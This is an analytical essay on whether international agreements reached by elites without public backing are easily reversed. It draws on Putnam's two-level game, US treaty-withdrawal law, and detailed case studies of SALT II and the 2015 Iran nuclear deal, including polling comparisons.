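# The reversal of international agreements negotiated by elites without public support

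## How international agreements are made and how they are undone

An international agreement is a promise between governments about what each will do, such as how many missiles it will keep or what tariffs it will charge. Heads of government, diplomats and technical experts negotiate most of these agreements in private, and voters hear about the result afterwards, if at all. An elite-brokered agreement is one that leaders, officials or experts negotiate without a public campaign for it.

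Several well-known international agreements have collapsed. The United States agreed to a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018, and it has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. A popular explanation is that hardly anyone outside the negotiations cared enough to defend these deals. The general claim is that agreements elites negotiate without public support are easier to reverse than agreements that have it. The comparison is necessary because every kind of agreement sometimes fails, and what would have saved the failed agreements cannot be learned from a list of them.

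### What counts as a reversal

A government reverses an agreement when it withdraws, refuses to ratify after signing, or openly abandons the terms. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as binding, often after a vote in a legislature.

A country can refuse to ratify an agreement without holding a vote. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement that set emission limits for industrialised countries, but no president ever sent it to the Senate. One reason, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, was that it included no commitments for developing countries whose emissions were growing.

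Withdrawal is more orderly. Many treaties have an exit clause. A member of NATO, for instance, can leave one year after giving notice. Some founding treaties of international organisations have no such clause, but this seems to matter little in practice. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for Good Authority, know of no case in which an organisation refused to let a member leave.

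In quiet non-observance, by contrast, a government stays in an agreement but stops doing what it requires. In 2025 the United States was still a party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments later concluded the Paris Agreement. It stayed away from key meetings that year and did not file a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions, and Just Security describes it as a "de facto non-Party". Quiet non-observance reduces an agreement's durability, which depends on governments observing the terms as well as on the agreement staying in force, but it is not a reversal. It is also hard to count, and any tally of formal exits omits it and so makes agreements look more durable than they are.

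### Four ways to lack public support

"Lacking public support" can describe at least four situations, and they predict different things about when an agreement should fall.

If a majority opposes an agreement, a politician can win votes by promising to leave it, so the reversal should come soon after an election and be popular. Agreements that most people opposed in polls when governments signed them should also be reversed more often than agreements that most people supported, which is fairly easy to check.

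Alternatively, a majority may favour an agreement without caring much about it. Public support (the share of people who favour the agreement when asked) is then high, but salience (how much attention people pay to the issue and how much it affects their vote) is low. A leader who dislikes the agreement can drop it with almost no political consequences. If this is the usual situation, reversals should follow changes of government even though public opinion has barely changed. They should also be mildly unpopular, and voters are unlikely to punish leaders for them.

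When the public has never heard of an agreement, voters exert no pressure to keep or end it. Its survival then depends on the officials who run it and on whether any government makes the effort to end it. Obscurity might well protect the agreement, but that protection could fail if a prominent politician attacks it and people with no view of their own adopt the politician's.

Finally, the agreement may have no domestic constituency, that is, no organised groups in the country that gain from it and will defend it. If an agreement's survival depends on such groups, polls should be poor predictors of it. An agreement that most voters dislike could last for decades because one industry profits from it, and a popular agreement could fall to a small group of determined opponents.

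An agreement can lack public support, a solid constituency, or both. Voters may know nothing of a convention on shipping documents that every port operator and insurer relies on. Those users give the convention a solid constituency, so it would be a mistake to predict its collapse because people in a survey hadn't heard of it.

### Bargaining abroad and winning approval at home

The usual starting point is the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator has to get that agreement past the people at home whose approval it needs. Both sides must approve the same text, so the vote at home is yes or no, and any amendment reopens the talks. Putnam calls the set of deals that would pass at home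 each side's "win-set", and an agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

Suppose that two countries, Norland and Sudland, share a fishery and bargain only over Norland's share of the catch. Norland's parliament will pass any deal that gives its fleet at least 40 per cent. Sudland's senate has 90 members and requires a two-thirds majority, or 60 votes. Fifty senators would accept a Norland share of up to 50 per cent, another twelve, from fishing ports, would accept up to 38 per cent, and the remaining 28 oppose any deal. Both governments favour 45 per cent and sign a treaty on those terms. It gets 50 votes in Sudland's senate, which would have been enough under a simple-majority rule, but it fails under the two-thirds rule. No other share could have passed both legislatures under that rule, because Sudland's senate would approve at most 38 per cent and Norland's parliament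 requires at least 40.

Sudland's government wanted to keep its promise but could not. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and uses voluntary defection for cases where a government breaks an agreement because it prefers not to comply. He points out that negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never bring home an agreement that was bound to be rejected, so failures like Sudland's happen only when someone misjudges the votes.

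The model also gives some reasons to doubt that public indifference dooms an agreement. When a deal's gains or losses fall on a few people, Putnam expects those people to have special influence over ratification, as Sudland's port senators do. Publicity often draws in groups who lose little if there is no agreement, which shrinks the win-set. Putnam gives this as one reason diplomats value secrecy. Public inattention may therefore be what makes an elite-brokered agreement possible.

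Putnam's main example is an agreement that held, reached at the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to try for 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Congress had been blocking decontrol, and Carter's closest political aides opposed it too. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted, so he could have taken the benefits without keeping his promise. Instead, in April 1979, he ordered a gradual decontrol that brought prices up to world levels by October 1981. Putnam argues that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that the other governments were demanding. If that is right, support inside the government can sometimes substitute for public support, though this is a single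 case and an unusually successful one.

The model mostly concerns how agreements get approved, whereas the claim is about whether they last. One can extend the model by treating each new government as a new domestic test of the agreement, with new players and perhaps a different voting rule. In the United States, the rule for leaving an agreement is very different from the rule for joining one.

### The forms a US commitment can take

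In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko calls the United States an anomaly because it has two instruments for making binding agreements, the treaty and the executive agreement. Both are treaties under international law, but American law uses that word only for agreements that go through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. The United States also makes political commitments, which are not legally binding. The table is based on Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), which was written for members of Congress.

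| Form | Approval needed at home | How the United States leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | By modern practice the president gives notice alone; whether Congress can prevent this is in dispute |
| Executive agreement with authority from Congress | Simple majorities in both houses, before or after the negotiation | As the authorising statute provides; where it sets no limit, presidents claim the power to leave alone |
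| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | The president ends it alone |
| Political commitment | None | The president drops it alone, without breaking any law |

A further type of executive agreement draws its authority from an earlier treaty, whose terms may then control the exit.

Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are executive agreements. Congress usually authorises these in advance through broad statutes, so it never votes on most of them individually. It did vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) after the negotiators had finished. Even so, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2018 that the president could leave NAFTA without asking Congress. Some lawyers objected that the Constitution gives Congress control of foreign commerce, but no court settled the matter because a new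 trade agreement replaced NAFTA.

Some agreements do not fit neatly into one category. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, classify the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement made on the president's own authority. Mulligan places it among newer agreements for which the Obama administration claimed a mixture of authorities, including existing statutes. The classification made little difference to the agreement's durability, since one president joined it and a later one withdrew, both without a Senate vote.

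Political commitments can carry considerable moral weight. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises about borders and human rights, were political commitments, as are most of the declarations on AI that governments have adopted at summits since 2023. The public has not heard of some commitments because it had no way to. A US law that took effect in September 2023 requires the executive branch to report significant non-binding commitments to Congress and publish them. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the online publication Lawfare, which accuses the State Department of failing to disclose both binding and non-binding agreements. A federal court allowed the case to go ahead on 31 August 2026.

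Form does seem to matter for survival: Nyarko finds that Article II treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements.

### Leaving a treaty without the Senate

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how withdrawal has worked in practice. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for most of the nineteenth century Congress and the president shared such decisions. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own. Over the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to end treaties without Congress.

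US courts have declined to rule on whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. When President Carter ended the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who holds the power. Four justices called it a political question, meaning one for Congress and the president to settle. In 2002 a lower court dismissed a similar challenge to President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

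Defenders of the president's power to withdraw from treaties unilaterally compare treaties to appointments. The Senate must confirm many senior officials, but the president can usually dismiss them without its consent. Critics compare treaties to statutes, which only a new act of Congress can repeal. Defenders reply that Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto, whereas no treaty can be made without the president. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would take the same kind of approval as joining it.

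Most scholars accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty without legislative approval if international law allows the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has set a limit. The dispute is over cases where Congress has set one. A 2019 statute required 120 days' notice to Congress before any exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly observation aircraft over each other's territory. The first Trump administration left in 2020 without giving that notice, and the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president. In 2023 Congress went further and prohibited any president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service thinks courts would now find it harder to dismiss a challenge to a NATO withdrawal as a political question. A plaintiff would still have to show that the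 withdrawal injured them personally, which may be the greater obstacle.

The climate convention shows that a Senate vote does little to protect a treaty when Congress has not restricted withdrawal. The Senate approved the convention without opposition in 1992. In January 2026 President Trump directed the United States to withdraw, again without consulting the Senate. The exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Nevitt and Patel expect the withdrawal to stand, but they think a future president could rejoin by relying on the 1992 vote, which would make membership depend on who holds the White House.

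### Parliamentary systems

In a parliamentary system, the government that negotiates an agreement normally has a majority in the legislature, so it can usually pass what it signs. Failure to ratify is therefore rarer than under a separation of powers. Putnam argues that the separation of powers gives US negotiators a smaller win-set (the range of agreements that could be ratified at home) than many of their counterparts have, and makes those counterparts warier of dealing with them.

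Other governments can sometimes leave an agreement as easily as the United States can. Canada's government gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 without seeking a vote in Parliament. Courts in some other countries have been more willing to intervene than American courts. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice to leave the European Union. A month later a South African court blocked the government's exit from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it.

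### Why the famous cases are American

Most of the reversals that people cite are American, but other countries account for most withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations by 127 countries between 1914 and 2022. They put the historical US total at 18, roughly one in twenty. That is still high for a single country, since countries that have withdrawn at least once average about three withdrawals each. These figures, from Good Authority, exclude arms treaties without a permanent headquarters and executive agreements such as the Paris Agreement, so they don't show how unusual the United States is in the cases that get the most attention.

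American exits are famous partly because they matter more. When the largest historical emitter of greenhouse gases leaves a climate agreement, the other members have to ask whether it still works. But the United States also has unusual rules for joining and leaving agreements. The Senate can fail to reach the two-thirds vote needed for a treaty that a simple majority would have approved, and a new president can withdraw from an agreement on their own. Either rule can end or block an agreement that most voters like, so anyone who studies only American cases risks blaming public indifference for failures caused by these rules.

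A second bias would remain even with cases from every country, which is that people remember agreements because they collapsed. Few voters could name ten of the 7,966 treaties and executive agreements in Nyarko's data, all of which the US government listed as in force between 1982 and 2012.

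## SALT II, the arms treaty that was shelved and then observed

The United States and the Soviet Union kept broadly to the limits in SALT II for almost seven years, slightly longer than the treaty's term. People usually remember the treaty as a failure because the US Senate never approved it.

SALT II was named after the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in November 1972 under President Nixon. Two years later, President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the main numerical limits at Vladivostok. President Carter proposed much deeper cuts in March 1977, but Moscow refused, and the treaty he and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 was close to the terms Ford had negotiated.

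SALT II was in almost every respect an agreement negotiated by elites. *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982) describes how a committee of weapons specialists in Washington managed the treaty's politics as well as its technical details. Until Carter sent the treaty to the Senate, no Defense Department official ranked assistant secretary or above had permission to argue for it in public. The administration feared that open discussion of Soviet concessions would wreck the talks.

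### What the treaty limited

The treaty set four ceilings, each within the one above it. The figures come from a Federation of American Scientists history of the treaty.

| What counted towards the ceiling | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, plus heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 |
| Launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
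| Launchers for missiles with several warheads, on land or at sea | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers for missiles with several warheads | 820 |

It also banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, limited each side to one new type of these missiles, and barred both from adding warheads to existing types. Each country would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and listening posts, and both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The treaty was to run to the end of 1985.

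The ceilings were high enough that the United States would not have had to dismantle any launchers, though the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle between 250 and 300. The Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for disarmament, complained in *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves* (F.A.S. Public Interest Report, 1979) that the treaty probably ruled out "hardly a single thing either side desired to do".

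### Support for arms control and support for the treaty

Between 1977 and 1979 the pollster Louis Harris repeatedly asked Americans whether they favoured the United States and the Soviet Union "coming to a new SALT arms agreement". Between 67 and 80 per cent did. Many of them can't have known much about it. When CBS News and The New York Times asked in January 1979 which countries were involved in the SALT treaty, only 23 per cent of respondents named both, and 53 per cent gave no answer.

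Carter's advisers disagreed about what such figures meant. Pat Caddell, the president's pollster, expected people who wanted an arms agreement to support SALT II. Opinion analysts at the State Department thought people could want an agreement without supporting this one, and *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989) shows that they were right. In 1979, NBC News and the Associated Press asked about both in the same surveys. Support for some agreement to limit nuclear weapons stayed at about 70 per cent. Interviewers asked people for their opinion of SALT II only if they said they had heard or read enough to have one.

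| 1979, per cent of all respondents | March | May | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard enough | 79 | 64 | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Favoured SALT II | 13 | 26 | 21 | 20 | 25 |
| Opposed SALT II | 6 | 7 | 17 | 23 | 26 |
| Not sure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Platt describes the same series as a collapse in support, from 72 per cent in the spring to 43 per cent in September. Those percentages leave out everyone who had not heard enough. When those people are included, support was about the same in October as in May and opposition had almost quadrupled, so more public attention did not help the treaty. Most people who made up their minds over the summer seem to have opposed it, although separate samples can't show how individuals' views changed.

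The treaty remained a low priority for the public throughout. When Harris listed ten issues in May 1979 and asked which was most important for Congress to act on, 31 per cent chose inflation and 2 per cent chose SALT. In March the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the treaty, had asked people how they would react if one of their senators voted against it. Sixty-one per cent said it would make little difference, 18 per cent said they would be less inclined to re-elect the senator, and 14 per cent said they would be more inclined to. Some of the group's other questions were loaded, but this one was fairly neutral. A senator could evidently vote no with very little electoral risk.

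Graham, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at the time, compared more than 500 surveys taken between 1938 and 1988 with four episodes: the post-war plan for international control of atomic energy, the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the SALT I agreements of 1972, and SALT II. He found that opinion on arms control was stable, and that about twice as many people knew about nuclear weapons as knew about agreements to limit them. He also rejected the view, which he said most of Carter's officials held, that the public has no influence on arms control decisions.

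In Graham's account, public opinion's influence on policy depends on the size of the majority. Opinion below 50 per cent rarely affects policy, and a popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 per cent, though at some political risk. Support of 60 to 69 per cent can overcome resistance inside the government. At 70 to 79 per cent it deters opponents from fighting, and above that it overwhelms them. Support for SALT II never exceeded about 40 per cent. SALT I was very popular, and the Senate approved its treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2.

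The problem with this scheme is that its predictions depend on which poll question one uses. On the general question, SALT II had 70 per cent support and should have been safe. Graham replies that this support kept negotiations going, since no opponent dared to call for an end to them, but did not carry over to a specific treaty text. That seems right for SALT II, but four episodes are too few to establish five thresholds.

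### Committed opponents and lukewarm supporters

Opponents of the treaty organised years before it existed. The Committee on the Present Danger, whose members included the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, existed to warn Americans about Soviet military power. In the Senate the leading critic was Henry Jackson, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on arms control. According to the historian Oyos, these critics argued that the treaty would tip an already worsening military balance towards Moscow and allow improvements to Soviet missiles that the United States could not reliably detect. Nitze's biography, in *The Nitze Scenario*, adds that he disagreed with Carter's team about the treaty's effect on Congress. They believed it would make Congress more willing to pay for new American weapons, while he expected a modest deal to make Congress less willing.

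The critics considered Paul Warnke too soft, and an early vote on him showed how much support they had. In March 1977 the Senate confirmed him as chief negotiator by only 58 to 40 (Voteview, *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*). Platt notes that the 40 votes against him were six more than the 34 needed to block a treaty.

Graham doubts that the Committee changed many minds. Americans were already becoming more hawkish before it was organised, and he estimates that it shifted support for the treaty by at most 10 percentage points, and possibly not at all. The Committee skilfully focused on Soviet strength and American military spending, on which much of the public already agreed with it, rather than the treaty's clauses. It also claimed to have turned the public against SALT II, and because no opposing group disputed this, its standing with politicians rose.

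The treaty's supporters were far less enthusiastic. The Federation of American Scientists had helped set up a citizens' campaign called Americans for SALT, but the newsletter that printed the campaign's founding statement also carried a debate over whether the Senate should send the treaty back for deeper cuts. The administration presented SALT II as a small step towards a better agreement, which gave senators who cared about disarmament little reason to fight for it. Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979) reported that Edmund Muskie and George McGovern, both liberal Democrats, voiced doubts at the Senate hearings.

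Officials toured the country giving speeches about the treaty's details, but in Gallup's surveys about 6 per cent of the public could name an advantage of SALT II that was even remotely connected with its purpose. One of the easiest points to explain was that the Soviet Union would have to destroy missiles and the United States would not. This might have reassured the many people who suspected that Moscow had outwitted the American negotiators. Graham found that the experts who wrote the speeches put this point in the last paragraphs because they knew that so few missiles made no strategic difference.

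No industry or region stood to gain from the treaty either. It had sympathisers, but hardly anything that could be called a domestic constituency.

### From Vienna to Afghanistan

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. The White House had hoped to win over Howard Baker, the Republican leader, but he soon announced that he would vote against it. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, was still undecided when he met Brezhnev on 4 July to explain how the Senate would proceed. Brumage records in *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* that Byrd eventually supported ratification, even though he was receiving many letters and petitions against it from his home state of West Virginia.

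The Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings in July, and the full Senate was expected to take up the treaty by October. In September, news came that a Soviet combat brigade was stationed in Cuba. The treaty had nothing to do with Cuba, but critics had always wanted to make arms control conditional on Soviet behaviour elsewhere. Voters don't seem to have made that connection themselves. By October, 87 per cent of people in a Gallup survey had heard about the troops, and when Gallup asked them what the United States should do, only 2 per cent suggested holding up or rejecting SALT.

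The undecided senators also wanted incompatible things. Sam Nunn, an influential Democrat on defence, asked for a real increase of 4 to 5 per cent in the defence budget in exchange for his vote, according to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*. McGovern worried that the administration would try to win votes with new weapons such as the MX missile. A concession to one side could therefore lose votes on the other.

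In November Iranian militants took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. By early December both sides in the Senate expected no floor debate before January, and The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) attributed the delay to the Iranian crisis and a crowded calendar. Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan at the end of the month. On 3 January 1980 Carter wrote to Byrd asking the Senate to "delay consideration" of the treaty, but he did not withdraw it.

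### Whether the treaty was already lost

Carter's officials later blamed the Soviet Union. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a reference to Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa, and that the Senate would probably have approved a treaty finished eight to twelve months earlier. Ronald Reagan, then running for president, said that Afghanistan had given Carter a convenient way to avoid a defeat. Each man had an interest in his own version, so the vote counts made at the time are better evidence.

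While the talks were still under way, Time's *Coming Closer to SALT II* counted about 40 senators in favour and at least 20 firmly against. Reports from July 1979 describe a large undecided bloc. When Byrd came out for the treaty, he warned that the result might be impossible to predict because some colleagues would not declare their positions until they voted. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980), published in The New York Times the day after Carter's request, reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by the newspaper, had pointed to a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

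Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and later turned against the treaty, gave the lowest estimate of its support. He recalled that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water for several months" before the invasion, but he was a partisan speaking long afterwards. Oyos thinks ratification had become too close to call.

No count shows the 67 votes the treaty would have needed if every senator voted, and only Rowny's recollection shows 34 senators firmly against it. Most likely, SALT II was heading for defeat by the autumn but could still have passed until the invasion made defeat certain. Even Rowny's 55 votes would have been enough under a simple-majority rule.

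Platt believes that better political management might have saved the treaty. His examples are fairly persuasive on individual votes. Senator John Glenn, who worried about detecting Soviet cheating, asked in November 1977 for a simple table showing how well the United States could monitor each weapon. He got it from a mid-level official about eight months later, while agencies were still arguing over the numbers, and he eventually opposed the treaty. In the spring of 1979, Baker offered to mediate between the White House and sceptical senators, but the White House declined. It is less clear that better management would have moved a dozen senators, particularly as Baker wanted to be president.

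In October 1980, Southerland's *Carter plans early push for SALT* reported that the president still meant to raise ratification with Senate leaders after the November election, which he then lost to Reagan. In a Harris poll soon afterwards, 64 per cent agreed with Reagan that the treaty should be scrapped and talks begun again, although 83 per cent in a Harris poll that autumn thought it vital to reach an agreement limiting nuclear arms.

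### Why both governments kept to the limits

Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev said much the same. Reagan, who had condemned the treaty as "fatally flawed", made a similar promise in May 1982. He accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985 but renewed the pledge in June 1985. He abandoned the policy on 26 May 1986, nearly five months after the treaty would have expired.

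International law partly explains why the two governments observed SALT II without ratifying it. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. This duty is weak, and Reagan could have ended it by announcing that the United States would not join. In practice, the two governments were observing a political commitment, and each side's restraint depended on the other's.

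The best explanation is that compliance required little of either country. In February 1979, four months before the signing, the F.A.S. Public Interest Report argued that SALT II might well be observed even if it were defeated, because it blocked so little that either government actively wanted to do. It pointed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and which both countries were observing even though the Senate had not ratified it. The modest limits that dampened disarmament supporters' enthusiasm for SALT II also made it easy to keep. Oyos adds that the treaty's counting rules and limits helped each side judge what weapons the other had, which became more useful as relations worsened.

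Observance was weaker where the treaty required more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists Reagan's complaints that the Soviet Union had deployed a second new type of intercontinental missile, encoded data from its missile tests, and exceeded the permitted number of launchers and bombers. Only the last limit would have required the Soviet Union to destroy weapons it already had.

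SALT II is therefore a reversal, since the United States signed it and never ratified it, but it lasted well in practice. A count based on legal status would record only the failure to ratify, just as it misses cases where states quietly fail to observe agreements that are legally in force. The claim that agreements without public support are easily undone fits the Senate's treatment of SALT II better than it fits the next six years, when the limits held without ratification, organised support or much public interest.

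Without a ratified treaty, the Soviet Union still had no legal duty to dismantle its extra launchers, and the two countries never held the third round of SALT talks, in which they had agreed to seek "significant and substantial reductions".

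## The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, needed and got the support of only about one third of the Senate, whereas SALT II had needed the votes of two thirds. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, when it was more popular than it had been during its review in Congress.

### The exchange and its legal form

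Iran reached the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection of it. In return, it got relief from most of the American, European and UN sanctions imposed over the programme.

The deal's main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Power stations typically use fuel with less than 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes roughly nine tenths of the effort of reaching weapons grade, according to Kerr and Katzman (2018) in *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. The deal held Iran to 3.67 per cent for fifteen years. Iran also had to give up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and stop using about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. US intelligence officials estimated that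 Iran would then need a year to make enough material for a weapon, up from two or three months.

Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief, which began on 16 January 2016, the day the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, certified that Iran had taken the required steps. If Iran later broke its promises, any of the other parties could trigger a "snapback" of UN sanctions, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

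For the United States, the deal was a political commitment with no legal force of its own. When Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked why the text sent to Congress had no signatures, the State Department replied that nobody had signed it and that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, explains that President Obama needed nothing stronger to carry out the American side of the deal, because the laws that imposed American sanctions also let the president waive them. A later president could use the same powers to bring the sanctions back.

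In March 2015, before the deal was reached, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators had already warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement Congress had not approved. Law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove disputed this legal reading. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) treats the reply to Pompeo as settling the matter in the senators' favour.

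### Passing Congress without a majority

Congress insisted on reviewing the deal anyway. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1 in May 2015, stopped the president from waiving sanctions during the review. It let the deal go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval. The Forward's *Americans Split on Iran Deal, Poll Says* reported that Congress had until 17 September to do so and that Obama had said he would veto such a resolution. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so 34 senators were enough to save the deal, whereas SALT II, as a treaty, would have needed 67 to approve it.

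The White House gathered its votes while the deal was doing badly in most polls. On 1 September The Washington Post, quoted by Media Matters (2015), noted that a Quinnipiac University poll had found 25 per cent in favour and 55 per cent against, yet Obama was close to the 34 senators he needed to sustain a veto. He eventually had 42, enough to make a veto unnecessary. On 10 September, 58 senators (all 54 Republicans and four Democrats) voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two fewer than the Senate's rules required. Two more attempts over the following week got 56 votes each. The House of Representatives rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 votes to 162. The deal took effect in October despite majority opposition in both houses.

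Surviving the review gave the deal no extra legal protection. Weybrecht points out that the review act only delayed the waivers and left the underlying sanctions law unchanged.

### Why two polls differed by 30 points

It is hard to say how unpopular the deal was because polls differed. Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015) reported that 21 per cent approved of it and 49 per cent disapproved in early September 2015. A Washington Post/ABC News poll that began on the last day of Pew's interviews found 51 per cent in favour.

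Pew asked people how much they had heard about the agreement and then whether, "from what you know", they approved of it. The Post/ABC interviewers described the deal first, telling everyone that the United States and other countries would lift sanctions and that Iran would agree not to produce nuclear weapons. They told only half the sample that inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities and that sanctions would return if Iran cheated. Jewish Virtual Library's *American Public Opinion Toward War With Iran* gives the results for both halves.

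| September 2015, per cent | In favour | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, no description | 21 | 49 | 30 |
| Post/ABC, sanctions relief for no nuclear weapons | 45 | 44 | 11 |
| Post/ABC, the same plus inspectors and renewed sanctions | 51 | 41 | 8 |

Support was 24 points higher with the shorter description than with Pew's question, which is most of the gap. It was another six points higher when the description also mentioned the inspectors and the threat of sanctions, though some of that could be chance. Opposition varied much less than support. It seems that many people without an opinion of the deal favored it once an interviewer had explained it.

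Pew and the Post/ABC poll used different samples, so comparing their results is not a controlled test. In August 2015 iMediaEthics, a website that monitors journalism, came closer to one by asking each half of a single sample a different question. According to its *Final Topline Results* (2015), 17 per cent of those who heard no description of the deal wanted Congress to support it, 24 per cent wanted Congress to oppose it, and 57 per cent were unsure. Among those who heard the longer Post/ABC description, 44 per cent wanted Congress to support the deal, 40 per cent wanted it to oppose the deal, and 14 per cent were unsure. But only the first group was offered "unsure" as an answer, so the test can't separate the effect of describing the deal from the effect of pressing people to choose.

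The interviewers also asked people how upset they would be if Congress did the opposite of what they wanted. In the group that heard the description, 22 per cent supported the deal and would be upset to lose it, while 34 per cent opposed it and would be upset if it passed. The deal's four-point lead in this group came entirely from people who would not be very upset if Congress went against them. iMediaEthics' *Three of four Americans don't know what Iran nuclear deal is* (2015) reports that only a quarter of the group that heard no description could identify the deal's purpose from a list. Eleven per cent thought it allowed Iran to build a few nuclear weapons.

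Describing the terms also narrowed the gap between the parties. Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015) compares its July survey with a Post/ABC poll from the same week. In Pew's survey, 13 per cent of Republicans and 50 per cent of Democrats approved of the deal. In the Post/ABC poll, which described the terms, 41 per cent of Republicans and 69 per cent of Democrats supported it. People who know little about a deal except which president made it may simply be following their party when they answer. Experiments on partisan signals test this possibility directly.

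Despite the debate in Congress, the share of Americans who had heard at least a little about the deal fell from 79 to 69 per cent between July and September. Approval held steady at about three quarters among Democrats who had heard a lot about it, so Pew's 21 per cent approval figure partly reflects supporters who had stopped paying attention.

Neither poll was wrong. Pew's question is the better guide to whether the public would defend the deal, since politicians who attack an agreement don't first explain its inspection terms. The Post/ABC question is the better guide to what people might accept if someone explained it to them. Researchers at the University of Maryland went much further and had voters weigh arguments for and against the deal and its alternatives. According to a compilation by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), 55 per cent finally recommended approving the deal,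 even though 68 per cent had found the argument that it would help Iran get a bomb at least somewhat convincing.

### The lobbies and the missing businesses

Both sides campaigned hard in 2015. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, attacked the emerging deal in a speech to Congress in March. That summer the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, the largest pro-Israel lobby, set up a group to advertise against the deal, with a reported budget of at least $20 million. J Street, a smaller and more liberal pro-Israel group, campaigned for it along with arms control organisations, former diplomats and scientists, who had far less money.

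Supporters and opponents of the deal also fought over the polls. J Street polled American Jews using the favourable Post/ABC wording and found 60 per cent in support, while the office of the Senate Republican Leader circulated Pew's figures. A Reuters poll from August, also in USIP's compilation, may have been more useful to members of Congress. In it, 71 per cent of Republicans said they would be less likely to vote for a representative who supported the deal, compared with 17 per cent of Democrats.

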